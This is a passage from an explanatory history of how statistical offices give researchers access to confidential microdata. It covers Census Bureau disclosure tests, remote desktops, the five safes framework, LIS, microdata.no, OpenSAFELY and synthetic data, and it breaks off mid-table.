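The looser version checked only the numbers the user would see. In the table for men under 65, these are 6, 8 and 58, and none of them is 1. The stricter version also included the variables that defined the group, so it treated the request as a table of veteran status by sex and age. In this example that table has 18 cells, including those for men aged 65 and over. The 211 people in the area would then average fewer than 12 per cell, and the cell with only one man would count against the table.

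| | Looser version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Variables recovered per person, out of 21 | 3 to 17 | 0 to 4 |
| Typical result | 9.5 on average | Usually none |

The looser version was clearly unacceptable because the attack recovered at least three variables for every person. The stricter version was much better, but it still failed for some people. Results also varied with the pair of variables the attack started from. The attack on the looser version was even more successful when it started from sex and marital status instead of sex and age.

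Most of the risk came from tables with a few rare categories among many common ones. The common categories kept the mean and median cell counts high enough for the table to pass, even though some cells in the rare categories contained only one person. Three of the 14 age groups (15 to 17, 18 to 19, and 85 and over) accounted for 87% of the people who were alone in their cell. When the bureau's staff merged these groups into broader ones, the number of people with at least one recoverable variable fell by 79%.

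But staff would have had to examine every variable in this way and guess which ones users would combine. A researcher studying people over 85 would also have lost the age group they needed.

### Most detailed tables failed

The same rules also blocked a large share of harmless requests. The bureau's staff defined about 500 tables with one, two or three variables and tested each one for every state, county and tract. Most passed at the state level, though failures became noticeable in tables with close to 100 cells. Many more failed at the county and tract levels.

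| Cells in the table | Counties | Tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Usually pass | Usually pass, but many fail |
| About 10 | Not given | About one-third pass |
| About 15 | 53% pass | 18% pass |
| About 20 | Fewer than half pass | Not given |
| More than 40 | Most fail | Almost none pass |

A table of five age groups by three levels of education has only 15 cells, but a user who requested it for a tract would have been refused about four times out of five. More than three-quarters of the tables with three variables passed in fewer than 20% of tracts.

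Combining tracts did not help, because each one had to pass separately. The bureau's staff tested a table of race, with seven categories, for groups of three tracts. A user would have received the table only 7.1% of the time for tracts picked at random from the whole country. The rate rose to 11.2% for neighbouring tracts in the same state, because their populations tend to be similar.

### Why the Census Bureau stopped

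Changing the limits could not solve both problems. Freiman and colleagues added a minimum population rule to the three existing rules and tested every combination of 11 settings for each rule. For each combination, they compared the share of tables released with the share of people who were alone in a table cell and appeared in the released tables. Good rules would release most of the tables but expose few of those people.

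This was possible for tables of age alone, because most of the people who were alone in a cell were in relatively few tables. In tables of age by race, such people were spread over nearly all tracts, and the rules on the mean, the median and the population, each used alone, did slightly worse than releasing tables at random. Stricter settings held back many tables, but the remaining ones contained proportionally as many of these people, or more.

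The mean and median rules could fail even where a good solution existed. One table showed only whether people lived in a household or in group quarters, such as a dormitory or a nursing home. About one tract in a hundred had a single person in a cell, so the bureau could have withheld those few tables and released nearly everything else. Instead, the rules withheld many harmless tables and still let many of the risky ones through. A risky table could pass because a two-cell table with 200 people in one cell and one in the other has a mean and median of about 100.

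The bureau could have written separate rules for each combination of variables, but it would have lost the benefit of an automatic system. Freiman and colleagues concluded that no system producing tables from the internal file could be both useful and safe enough for this survey, and the bureau stopped work on MAS. It turned to altering the data before anyone queried them, mainly to synthetic data, which a statistical model generates to resemble the real records. Users would get more of the tables they asked for, but the numbers would no longer quite match the bureau's published ones.

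Like LISSY, MAS judged each query by itself. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2023) argues that an office can manage the risk only if it measures how much each new release adds to all the others, because enough aggregate statistics can be equivalent to the records themselves. Subtracting one table from another is a very small example of this.

### What this means for systems with approved users

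LISSY's users could subtract one result from another just as easily as an anonymous user of MAS, for example by requesting all men in a survey and then all men under 65. They could also write their own programs, which gave them many more ways to single out a person. The test is therefore good evidence that limits on cell size do not prevent subtraction.

The figure of 9.5 variables measures what somebody could have recovered, and is much weaker evidence of how often approved users would carry out such an attack. The attackers were employees who had the whole file and could confirm that a person was alone in a cell. MAS would have shown only estimates for the whole population, in which one respondent might appear as 20 people, so an outsider would first have had to find a suitable target in some other way, perhaps by knowing the neighbourhood.

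Geographic detail also matters. The Census Bureau wanted to offer tables for census tracts, while many of the files in LISSY had little geographic detail and RTRA showed no area smaller than a province. Most of the bureau's state-level tables passed. Its conclusion applied to the American Community Survey and to tables from records it had altered only slightly, so an office that offers less detail might reasonably decide differently.

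An office that approves its users can also threaten to withdraw their access, as LIS and IAB do. Lucero and colleagues thought that this threat might deter users at large institutions enough that an office could check some queries after returning the results. To do this, the office must know who sent the queries. The Census Bureau planned to record the queries to MAS but not who sent them, so it could not have told whether two queries used in a subtraction came from the same person.

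## Remote desktops replace most job submission, 2000s to 2020s

From 2002, statistical offices began to open remote desktops, on which approved researchers can see the records. An office has less reason to hide records from users it can identify and punish. In *Data Access Project* (2016), Green and Ritchie reviewed international practice for Australia's Department of Social Services and found that remote desktops had replaced most job submission systems. They thought job submission had satisfied neither the researchers nor the offices.

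### When the remote desktops opened

Denmark's statistical office opened the first remote desktop in 2002, for researchers across the country. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden were also early adopters, and Italy, Finland, Slovenia, Mexico and the US research organisation NORC followed later.

Statistics Netherlands began a pilot on the Danish model in mid-2005, described in *A Strategy for Controlled and Secure Access to Microdata at Statistics Netherlands* (Ten Bosch and Hoeve, 2006). Researchers identified themselves with a fingerprint and a digital certificate. They could start a long calculation, disconnect, and find it still running at the next login. The office could not stop researchers from photographing the screen, so it forbade this in its rules.

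The UK Office for National Statistics received the first application for its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in 2003. A panel spent some weeks on that application and on another in 2008, after the law changed, and used both as precedents. Staff approved the other 500 or more applications within days, sometimes hours. Users could log in to the laboratory only from the government's network, but the UK Data Archive and a group of four universities ran similar services that researchers could reach from the university network.

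Australia kept job submission for longer. Its job system, RADL, began running in April 2003 and was formally launched that November. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) designed its replacement, DataLab, in late 2015. RADL was still running when Parker (2017) described DataLab in *The DataLab of the Australian Bureau of Statistics*. At that time, researchers could use DataLab in ABS offices or through a trial of remote access. A product list on an ABS page last updated in November 2021 includes DataLab but not RADL, so RADL probably closed between 2017 and November 2021.

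| Office | Job submission | Its use | Remote desktop | Its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics Netherlands | Running by about 2004 | Little, up to 2006 | Pilot from mid-2005 | Not available |
| ONS | Staff-run service for one long-term study, still open in 2016 | Not available | From 2003 | Over 500 approved applications by 2016 |
| ABS | RADL, from April 2003 to between late 2017 and 2021 | Not available | DataLab, designed in late 2015 | 15,520 sessions in 2020–21 and 24,037 in 2021–22 |

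The DataLab figures, from *ABS DataLab output checking tools* (Chien 2024), rose 55% in one year. They can't be compared directly with job counts, because a researcher may run dozens of programs in one session. The number of people is harder to establish, but it was at least 217 in 2025, when that many active users answered the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *DataLab and Data Integration User Experience Survey*, up from 179 in 2023.

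### What researchers could not do by submitting jobs

The best evidence that researchers missed seeing the records comes from the Netherlands. Statistics Netherlands offered both job submission, which required no travel, and a room on its premises. In the two years before mid-2006, few researchers submitted jobs, while the number of half-day visits to the room kept increasing. According to sdcTools, Dutch researchers disliked the journey, but many evidently still preferred it to job submission. Ten Bosch and Hoeve expected job submission to become popular mainly among researchers who knew a data set well enough from earlier work to do without seeing it.

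Researchers look at records partly to find mistakes, such as an extra zero in somebody's income. On a remote desktop, a researcher can sort the file by income and compare the highest values with the same households' other answers. With job submission, the researcher would have to request results for a single household, which minimum group sizes are meant to prevent. RADL avoided this problem by allowing researchers to see 30 records, but Green and Ritchie object that the system then no longer hid the data.

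Researchers also look at records to check the variables they create. A program that should count the children under 18 in each household may include 18-year-olds by mistake. The error is obvious in a few rows of data but easy to miss in a table of averages.

Debugging is slow because when a Stata job fails, the researcher gets an error code but not the line that caused the error. A test file doesn't help if the error comes from something found only in the real data, such as an age of 999 for people who refused to answer.

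Linking two files produces many problems that are easier to diagnose when researchers can see the records. If 5% of the people in a tax file have no match in a hospital file, a researcher who sees only that figure has to guess why, while one who can see the unmatched records may notice that one file omits the leading zero from some postcodes.

Linked data have become much more important since the first remote desktops opened. Dutch researchers often wanted to combine their own data with the statistics office's. Australia's PLIDA, a collection of linked records about people, grew from nine data sets in 2017 to 168, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *PLIDA Board Annual Report 2025-26*. Researchers use PLIDA through DataLab, so some of DataLab's growth is probably due to the data rather than to the remote desktop.

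After an unexpected result, a researcher may need to look for outliers, then correct a variable and rerun the model, only to find that the result has changed again. This might take an afternoon at a remote desktop, but it could take weeks through the German statistical offices, where staff took several days to return each job.

LISSY kept its users despite all this. Green and Ritchie attribute this to simple and stable data, a large and established group of users, light-touch management of those users, and the goodwill LIS earned by being the first to offer remote access. They say other systems have found this goodwill hard to replicate. Another likely reason is that LIS staff, who can see the records, clean and convert the surveys before anyone submits a job, so LISSY users can skip much of the work that requires other researchers to see the data.

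### The five safes

Offices that moved to remote desktops gave up a strong protection and had to show that others could replace it. Many organise this discussion around the five safes framework, which Desai, Ritchie and Welpton set out in a 2016 paper. It divides the risk of giving access into five parts, each with its own question. The table applies these questions to LISSY and to a typical remote desktop.

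| Part | Question | LISSY | Typical remote desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Research only | Approval of each project |
| Safe people | Will the researchers behave properly? | Pledge and yearly registration | Training, and agreements with both researcher and employer |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify somebody? | Often capped incomes and little geographic detail | Often full detail, without names |
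| Safe settings | Does the system limit unauthorised use? | Command filter, no sight of records | Records on screen, no downloads |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Mostly software checks | Mostly staff checks |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, so an office can accept more risk in one part if it reduces the risk in another. Job submission relies mainly on the setting, whereas a remote desktop relies much more on the people and the output check.

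The move to remote desktops has often given researchers more detailed data, as well as letting them see the records. ABS put only altered files on RADL, but DataLab users can work with detailed linked files. According to Green and Ritchie, most remote desktops hold the most detailed data available, including postcodes, and some include tax reference numbers.

### The argument for trusting researchers

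Green and Ritchie argue against planning for the kind of intruder that much of the research on confidentiality assumes, such as a nosy neighbour, a campaigner who wants to embarrass the office, or a blackmailer. They had only hearsay, and no hard evidence, that any researcher had behaved like this in more than fifty years of research access around the world.

One objection is that nobody would notice a successful intruder. Green and Ritchie report that people who share their approach reply that quantum theory allows a chair to turn into a penguin, but offices don't keep a bucket of fish ready in case it happens. This comparison is bad because physicists can calculate that the chair will stay a chair, whereas nobody knows how often researchers look up a neighbour without getting caught.

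Their argument from incentives is more persuasive. Researchers need continued access to do their work and usually have nothing to gain from learning a stranger's income. But they want to finish their papers, and some will bypass the official procedure if it gets in the way. A very restrictive system can therefore cause the misconduct it is supposed to prevent.

Green and Ritchie conclude that offices should put more effort into training researchers and building good relationships with them. Nearly all the remote desktop services they examined gave training in both security and output checking. Chien reports that Green, Ritchie, Newman and Parker found in 2017 that researchers are more likely to act appropriately when an office treats them as trustworthy. ABS requires DataLab users to take a course and sign an undertaking. Wiltshire (2024) notes in *Developing canonical 'safe researcher' training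 materials for trusted research environments* that remote desktops offer fewer physical controls, and training matters more as physical protection gets weaker.

Green and Ritchie want offices to go further and assume they will release data unless there is a good reason not to. They admit that this is a minority view and the evidence for it is limited.

### The case for limiting what users can do

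Trust is much harder to establish with researchers in other countries, whereas a command filter works equally well on programs from anywhere. Green and Ritchie found that very few countries let researchers abroad use confidential data, and they list LISSY among the exceptions. One statistical office told them that the law allowed it to share data internationally, but that it didn't because it might be unable to prosecute if something went wrong.

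Australia shows the difference. RADL was open to approved researchers "throughout Australia and overseas" from its formal launch, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Improved access to ABS data for researchers and analysts* (2003). To use DataLab from abroad, a researcher now needs approval from the bureau's security and governance staff, from the organisations responsible for the data, and finally from the Australian Statistician, who heads the bureau. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Access outside of Australia* (2025) warns that approval is not guaranteed. (DataLab also holds more sensitive data than RADL did, which would justify some extra caution under any system.)

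Limiting commands also scales better than getting to know each user. The UK Data Archive gets about 1,000 new registrations a month across all its services, most of them for files with little risk. No office could get to know that many people, but software can check the thousandth user's program as easily as the first. In principle, users could be anonymous, though the US Census Bureau's failure with MAS shows how hard it is to design limits strong enough for that.

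Someone else may also gain access to a trusted researcher's account. Statistics Netherlands wanted to recheck the researcher's identity during long sessions, but its technical partner could not yet provide this. Anyone who sat down at an unattended desk could have looked through the records. A person who took over a LISSY account would still have to get records past the filters.

Agreements with employers, which are meant to strengthen good conduct, may have little effect. In the worst case, misuse of the UK Data Service's remote desktop can cost a university five years of funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. Green and Ritchie think this would be enough to close a social science department, but doubt that many universities know about the risk. They know of an administrator who refused responsibility for a colleague's misconduct because academics were "all free agents", then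 was surprised when the whole department was temporarily blacklisted.

Finally, an office that trusts its researchers must still check their results. ABS staff check by hand every result that a DataLab user wants to take out. Chien considers this neither scalable nor free from human error. Staff also have trouble catching disclosures that come from combining results from two projects. ABS has therefore built prototype tools that protect tables and regressions automatically and consistently across projects. Users of these tools can work freely with the records inside DataLab but cannot download the original tables.

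In 2006, Statistics Netherlands proposed a simpler approach: researchers would write their reports on the remote desktop itself, so that staff could check a draft report and ignore the intermediate results. This would save staff much the same work as IAB's later separation of previews from publication jobs, but it also let researchers see the data.

### What researchers actually do wrong

Green and Ritchie list the kinds of breach that researchers have committed. Only some of these require seeing the records, so the list can be used to compare remote desktops with job submission.

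| What researchers have done | Would job submission prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Taken notes from the screen | Yes, for individual records |
| Used phones or laptops in restricted rooms | It would remove most of the risk |
| Taken confidential data home to work on | Yes, if the filters work |
| Downloaded data without permission | Yes, if the filters work |
| Kept data for too long | Yes, if the filters work |
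| Ignored the rules on safe results | No, but an output check may catch it |
| Used data for a project without approval | No |
| Asked somebody with access to run an analysis for them | No |

According to Green and Ritchie, these people didn't know the rules, didn't know the consequences or took the easiest route. None of them was trying to identify anybody. Some specialists, including Ritchie, have proposed planning for a "lazy idiot" instead of an intruder. Eurostat uses the idea in its training but prefers the word "human".

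This evidence supports training researchers, but it also supports hiding the records from them. A lazy researcher can't leave a confidential file on a laptop if the system never releases one. Job submission would stop or reduce five of the eight kinds of breach if its filters work. The other three depend on the researcher's conduct under either system.

Nobody seems to have counted the breaches, so it is impossible to say whether users take notes from the screen every week or almost never. Much of what offices believe about their users comes from informal conversations, as Green and Ritchie acknowledge. Data managers suspect that academics who receive copies of files often fail to delete them at the end of a project. There is some evidence that government researchers are safer than others, and little sign that researchers in private companies are worse. Many data professionals think senior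 academics are the least likely to follow instructions.

The most serious breach in the review involved RADL, a job submission system. A team of Australian researchers systematically misused it to download data to their own machines, and newspapers reported the case widely. Green and Ritchie don't explain how the team got the data out, though RADL's allowance of 30 records would have been an obvious way. Statistical offices also discussed another RADL breach, which got much less publicity.

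Some people have concluded from this that ABS should have made the system stricter, and others that its restrictions and bad relationship with users led the team to break the rules. Both conclusions are plausible. The case is embarrassing for both sides because vetting had not stopped approved researchers from breaking the rules, and the technical limits had not kept the data on the bureau's computers.

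A remote desktop would probably have removed much of the team's motive for getting the data onto their own machines. If they wanted to look at the records and work faster, they could have done both on the bureau's server. A remote desktop would not have helped if they wanted to keep the data permanently.

### What LIS now lets researchers see

LIS was slow to follow the statistical offices, partly because it needs the consent of the countries that lend it data. By 2002 it was under pressure to release downloadable files. The World Bank and many national data producers already gave household income records to researchers who applied. Smeeding and colleagues conceded that LIS looked "backward" by comparison, but explained that most member countries' privacy rules made such a release impossible.

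Some researchers see the records themselves. LIS's *Visiting Scholars Program* offers visitors to Luxembourg "direct access" to the data, which LIS defines as not having to use the remote-execution system. Visitors work on a secure computer with no internet, email or storage devices. In 2021, LIS announced a pilot "virtual desktop" that would let researchers analyse the databases directly from a secured room at the London School of Economics (LSE).

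In November 2025 LIS extended this option to the SafePod Network. A SafePod is a small prefabricated room with a controlled door, a camera and a protected monitor, and the network has 24 of them, mostly at British universities, according to ADR UK's *SafePod Network*. Researchers usually work through a secure connection to data that stay with the organisation that holds them, though according to SafePod Network's *About A Safepod* the data can also be on an encrypted computer or hard drive.

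Researchers in a SafePod can almost certainly see individual records, though LIS does not say so outright. LIS's *Secure Data Access* offers "analyses directly on the LIS databases", wording very close to that used for the direct access visitors get in Luxembourg. Applicants must already be registered LISSY users, who can submit jobs and read the results from any computer with a web browser. They would gain nothing by booking a guarded room that gave them only results.

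This is still a cautious step. Only researchers based in the UK can apply, and a committee of staff from LIS and its LSE office decides on each project. Applicants must submit a CV and a project description, and students also need a letter of support. LIS then reviews every booking, and the researcher has to show identification and work under a camera, which is closer to visiting a guarded room than to logging in from an office. In 2016, Green and Ritchie reported that few organisations had adopted such pods, partly because the design implied that "the researcher can't be trusted". The implied distrust may help LIS, which has to reassure dozens of countries about researchers they have never met.

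Most LIS users live elsewhere and still have to choose between LISSY and a trip to Luxembourg. LIS evidently expects them to keep submitting jobs. Ten days after joining the SafePod Network, it released LISSY 10.0, which has newer versions of Stata and R and lets users stop a running job, according to LIS's *Inequality Matters* (2025).

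## Systems with limits built into the language or pipeline, 2014 to 2026

LISSY's software has to check programs for dangerous lines because they are written in languages that can print records. Norway's microdata.no, a web service for analysing population registers, has its own command language in which no command displays a record, so its operators don't need a blocklist like those for SAS and Stata. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the records of family doctors in England, lets researchers write ordinary R, Python or Stata but controls how their programs get data and where the results go. For two of its files, the US Census Bureau let researchers explore artificial records, then ran their finished programs on the real ones.

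### From RAIRD to microdata.no

Norwegian registers record everybody's education, jobs, income and welfare benefits. Researchers at approved institutions used to apply for copies to keep at their own site, which took a lot of time and paperwork. In 2012 the Research Council of Norway funded RAIRD (Remote Access Infrastructure for Register Data) with about €4 million, split equally between Statistics Norway and the Norwegian Centre for Research Data, an archive now part of the agency Sikt. According to Heldal, Johansen and Risnes in *Instant Access to Microdata*, RAIRD had to let users work online and combine data from different sources, but show them only statistical output that was safe to release. It was also meant to feel close to having the data on one's own computer, according to the council's project record.

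The result, microdata.no, opened in March 2018 with 124 variables on about 10 million people. Unlike RADL, it holds the data in full detail.

Microdata.no users don't need approval for individual projects. An employer or university signs a contract and registers its own staff and students, who can analyse every variable from the first day. Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg explain in *Microdata.no* that this is legally possible because users receive only anonymous results and so don't process personal data. If the system disclosed a single person's record, it would violate that person's privacy and undermine the legal basis for this quick access.

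Researchers abroad benefit much less, because users log in through Norway's national identity system, which requires a permanent or temporary Norwegian identity number. Schnelle and colleagues want to open the service to the other Nordic countries but still need a way to authenticate foreigners. LISSY, by contrast, has accepted jobs from other countries since the 1980s.

### A short script and its replies

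The language looks like Stata. Users can select people, create variables, merge data sets, run tables and regressions, and save data sets inside the system. Software inspects every command before returning its result.

*Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) calls this an analytical server, as opposed to a job server, which accepts nearly any program. It argues that a well-chosen set of commands can cover much of researchers' ordinary analysis, leaving only a very small group of experts who need unrestricted code. It describes microdata.no as an outstanding example.

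*Panel Data*, the log of a 2024 session for a study of car ownership, shows what a researcher gets back. The table follows the part of the log that counts Norwegian households by size, with variable names shortened and replies translated from Norwegian.

| Command | What it does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| `create-dataset people` | Starts an empty data set | A confirmation |
| `import db/BEFOLKNING_STATUSKODE 2005-01-01 as status` | Fetches everyone's residence status on 1 January 2005 | 6,846,031 people imported |
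| `keep if status == '1'` | Keeps only residents | 2,238,474 people removed |
| `import db/BEFOLKNING_HUSHNR 2005-01-01 as household` | Adds each person's household number | 4,607,557 people, of whom 3,957 have no number |
| `generate size = 1` | Gives each person the value 1 | 4,607,557 values created |
| `collapse(sum) size, by(household)` | Adds up the ones, leaving one record per household | 2,037,972 households |
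| `tabulate size` | Counts the households of each size | A table with 34 rows |

The researcher never sees the record of any person or household but can still follow what happened. If the second import had failed to match half the population, for example, the reply would have shown this immediately.

The researcher repeated nearly the same commands for each year, and the complete log fills 581 pages. No employee had to read any of it before the researcher did.

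### What microdata.no changes in the results

Users can create their own variables and groups, so they could single people out if microdata.no returned exact answers. Heldal and colleagues describe three protections in the 2018 version:

- A population had to contain at least 1,000 people before anyone could analyse it.
- Counts changed by up to five in either direction, and sums and similar figures also got some noise. The same request for the same population always got the same noise.
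- For every numerical variable, the lowest and highest 1% of values were replaced with less extreme ones, again each time the user narrowed the population. Statisticians call this winsorizing.

The first and third rules work well together. In a population of 1,000, the top 1% is ten people, so the ten highest incomes all become roughly equal to the eleventh, and about eleven people share the highest income in the results. In a group of 50, the top 1% would be half a person, so the rule might change nothing.

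Winsorizing may also stop the dummy-variable regression that revealed household 5's income. If a dummy is 1 for only one person in 1,000, that 1 falls in the top 1% of values. If microdata.no winsorizes the dummy like any other variable, it becomes 0 for everyone and the regression can't use it.

Winsorizing is a problem for anyone who studies extreme values. Suppose 990 people earn €40,000 and ten earn €1,000,000. The true mean is €49,600, but winsorizing lowers it to €40,000 and removes any sign of the ten high incomes. Heldal and colleagues still preferred winsorizing to differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much any result can depend on one person, because they thought the noise it requires would damage the results too much.

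The household table shows how the changes look in practice. These are some of its rows.

| Persons in household | Households reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 792,847 |
| 4 | 269,057 |
| 7 | 5,703 |
| 18 | 5 |
| 24 | 5 |
| 43 | 5 |

Ten of the 34 rows contain exactly 5 and none contains less, so microdata.no evidently doesn't show smaller counts. There may have been only one household with 43 members. Some sizes, such as 25 and 42, are missing, and a reader can't tell whether households of those sizes existed.

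The rows add up to 2,037,980, eight more than the printed total. Multiplying each size by its count gives 4,603,904 people, about 300 more than the number of people who have a household number. These differences hardly matter in a table this large, but a researcher interested in very large households would learn almost nothing from it.

The replies to the earlier commands, by contrast, add up exactly (6,846,031 − 2,238,474 = 4,607,557). Microdata.no may leave such counts unaltered, in which case a user could write a description meant to fit only one person, exclude whoever matches it, and see whether the reply was "1 removed". Or it may calculate the number removed as the difference between two altered counts, which would be much safer.

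Klungre (2025), in *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no*, gives a more recent list of protections: noise that depends on the population, suppression of small groups, winsorizing and less precise output. Risnes (2023), in *microdata.no*, also shows that scatterplots group nearby people into hexagons, which avoids the one dot per person in LIS's example.

### Can a user still work around the limits?

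A user might try to find out whether a neighbour receives a disability benefit by counting the recipients in a population of several thousand, then counting them again without the neighbour. The true difference is 1 or 0, but each count can be off by up to five, so a true difference of 1 could appear as anything from −9 to 11.

Repeating the two requests doesn't help, because the noise stays the same. But the user could repeat the subtraction on many different populations, for example by adding a different town each time. If every population gets its own noise, and values from −5 to 5 are equally likely, a single difference has a typical error of about 4.5. The average of 400 differences would have a typical error of about 0.2, which is small enough to tell 0 from 1.

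A real attack would be harder, since the user has to describe the neighbour precisely enough to exclude only that person, and 800 nearly identical requests would look odd in the logs. Schnelle and colleagues still go too far when they write that users are unable to manipulate the tool to reveal confidential information. Klungre explains that the noise and other protections are needed because, even with the records hidden, users could infer confidential information by combining the results of several queries.

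Statistics Norway has also added software that searches users' scripts for patterns of misuse. This is easier than it would be for SAS because the system's language has fewer ways to write the same request. The operators log all activity and can exclude users who break the contract, so even here the built-in limits depend partly on knowing who the users are.

### How many people use microdata.no

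*Mer forskning gjennom innebygd personvern* (Risnes and Johansen 2019) and *microdata.no* (Gløersen 2024), two sets of slides, provide some information about the years between the launch and the most recent count.

| Time | Variables | Institutions | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 124 | 13 | Not given | Heldal and colleagues |
| November 2019 | 142 | 35 | 400 | Risnes and Johansen |
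| February 2024 | 492 | Not given | About 1,500 registered, up to 200 active in a month | Gløersen |
| After February 2024 | Over 700 | Close to 80 | Over 700 employees and 200 students | Schnelle and colleagues |

The drop from 1,500 to about 900 is probably not a real decline, since the number of publications citing the service rose from over 200 to about 500 between the last two counts. Gløersen may have included everyone who had ever registered. LISSY had 213 active users a year worldwide in the early 2000s, and microdata.no has had almost as many in a single month.

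Norwegian researchers were sceptical at first about a service that would never show them individual records. Heldal and colleagues attribute their change of mind to instant access, the absence of applications and the price. The service was free for the first two years, and institutions now pay a low subscription. In 2023 Risnes planned three minutes of a talk for a live comparison of men's and women's incomes in 2010 and 2021, less time than it took to fill in an application under the old procedure.

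The complaints are about what the language leaves out. Jannike Gottschalk Ballo, a doctoral researcher in Oslo, said in 2019 that the methods and graphs were limited, but she expected researchers to prefer microdata.no in very many cases because it saved time and money. Risnes and Johansen chose this quotation for a talk promoting the service, so they may have left out harsher critics. Their plans for the next version included more kinds of analysis and a better transition to borrowing the data.

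Researchers who need more than microdata.no offers can still apply for the actual files. According to Statistics Norway's *When to apply for microdata*, they can define the people and variables in microdata.no and attach the script to the application. This lets them check whether there are enough cases for the study before they apply.

### OpenSAFELY fixes the steps around the code

OpenSAFELY began with the Covid-19 pandemic and is run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, with NHS England legally in charge of the data. Earlier plans to copy GP records into a central database had caused such distrust that three million people opted out of research. OpenSAFELY leaves the records in the data centres of the two companies that supply most English practices with software, and sends researchers' code there.

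Access to OpenSAFELY starts with project approval, which microdata.no doesn't require. The researcher then writes a program in two parts, as the Bennett Institute describes in *How OpenSAFELY works* (2025).

The first part extracts the data and must be written in ehrQL (Electronic Health Records Query Language), a language designed for turning doctors' records into a data set. For a study of asthma and hospital admissions, a researcher might ask for one row per patient with age, sex, an asthma diagnosis and the date of any admission. Doctors record asthma under many codes, so the researcher also supplies a list of the codes that count as asthma.

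The second part analyzes the extracted data set in R, Python or Stata, so a regression in the asthma study does not need access to the patients' other diagnoses. OpenSAFELY restricts the data that go into the analysis, whereas microdata.no restricts the analysis itself. OpenSAFELY's researchers can therefore use methods that nobody at OpenSAFELY anticipated.

Both parts have to run on dummy data first. OpenSAFELY generates random patients with the requested variables, and the researcher uses them to test the code on their own computer. That computer runs the same software versions as the data centre, which removes a common cause of crashes. NCHS gave ANDRE users made-up records in the 1990s, so the Bennett Institute exaggerates when it calls the dummy data a unique feature. However, NCHS staff had to prepare a test file for each project, while OpenSAFELY creates one automatically.

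The researcher stores the code on GitHub, a website for sharing programs, and presses a button to run it on the real records. A public web page lists every job, who requested it, and when. Researchers may develop their code privately but have to publish it once they share any results.

Publishing researchers' code makes some attacks much riskier for the attacker. If a researcher singled out a neighbour by age, town and diagnosis, strangers could read those search criteria in the published program. LIS also keeps users' past jobs, but only its own staff can search them. Someone still has to spot the attack, and most outsiders presumably read the code to check or reuse the science.

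### Four levels of access, and two people to check the results

OpenSAFELY divides the data into levels, each made from the one before and with its own permissions. OpenSAFELY's *Security* and *Security levels* documentation describes these levels.

| Level | Contents | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete, identifiable records at the software supplier | Query them through code |
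| 2 | Data under pseudonyms, including data from outside sources | Query them through code |
| 3 | The data set for one study, usually one row per patient | Run their analysis on it |
| 4 | Tables, statistics, model results and logs | Look at them |

Researchers can see only level 4, which they reach through a remote desktop inside the secure environment. A tool called Airlock displays the results there and blocks very large files and some file types. Access requires Windows, and according to OpenSAFELY's *Level 4 server*, users of newer Macs may have trouble.

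Level 4 must not contain identifiable information, but this depends partly on the researcher's care. A result reaches level 4 because the researcher has labelled it "moderately_sensitive" in the project's settings, and a researcher could label the wrong file by mistake. R can also print a few patients' rows into a log, much as SAS did when ANDRE's users made an error, and limits on file size and type would probably not catch a few lines.

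Nothing leaves the secure environment until people have checked it. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers first check their own results, then fill in a form that explains each file and the protections they have applied. Two trained checkers, who have passed an exam, review the files independently. They approve each one, ask for a change or reject it.

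The checkers might request changes if, for example, a table contains a small count. The researcher then has to make the changes and resubmit the file. The checkers reject a result if its type is not allowed at all, such as figures for a single doctor's practice, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023).

Most checks take less than 30 minutes and most requests are finished in fewer than seven days, so the wait is mainly time spent in a queue. If each of the two checkers needs half an hour, a request takes an hour of staff time, nearly four times the 16 minutes that IAB's staff spent on an average job. Medical records justify more caution, and a second checker may catch what the first one missed.

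As with IAB's previews, researchers can read their results in Airlock without waiting for the checkers, and they never ask for many of those results to be released.

By December 2024 OpenSAFELY had 181 projects from 32 organisations and 86 peer-reviewed papers, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). It covered the records of 58 million patients. Until then it had permission only for Covid-19 research. Government directions in 2025 opened it to any healthcare topic as a pilot, so the demand for output checks has probably grown. Doctors' organisations and the privacy group medConfidential, which had objected to earlier national schemes, wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY.

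### Exploring artificial records before the real run

Dummy data help researchers find bugs in their code but can't give them results, because randomly generated patients don't show whether asthma and admissions are related. Synthetic data are meant to show such relationships, because they come from a model fitted to the real file. The office can replace every value with a synthetic one, or only the values most likely to identify somebody.

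With a validation service, a researcher can explore the synthetic file freely, look at individual records and write the complete analysis. The researcher then sends the final program to the agency, which runs it on the real file, checks the results and returns them. The US Census Bureau provided this service for the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), a household survey, and for a file of business records. The business file was more ambitious because large firms are easy to recognise.

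This reduces the number of real jobs to those that matter, as JoSuA's publication mode does. Researchers can also use the artificial records to look for mistakes, so they no longer have to work without seeing any records.

But a researcher can find only the relationships that the model captures. In the six-household example, the mean income is €29,667 in North and €40,333 in South. If the agency's model left out districts and drew incomes from the same distribution in both, a researcher would find little difference on average and might drop the subject without requesting a run on the real data.

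The opposite mistake, in which the synthetic file shows a difference that doesn't exist, is less serious because the researcher submits the program and the real run corrects it. Validation therefore protects against false discoveries much better than against missed ones. A measure of uncertainty would help, and according to *Confidentiality and linked data*, some American online services provide one with the result. Höninger's Morpheus would have provided one for every query.

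Synthetic records can also reveal information about real people. If the agency replaces only some values, the rest may still identify a person, and a model that fits the real data very closely reproduces some of the disclosure risk in the real data. *Confidentiality and linked data* considers these risks fairly small, based on evidence from released files, and adds that future improvements in matching are less of a threat to artificial records.

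American researchers have published analyses of synthetic data, whereas European offices have mostly wanted it for teaching, rough analyses and testing code. IAB's remote desktop nevertheless works on the same principle, but it alters only the most sensitive details, so its researchers should miss fewer relationships than with a fully synthetic file.

### How the three approaches compare

| | microdata.no | OpenSAFELY | Synthetic data with validation |
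|---|---|---|---|
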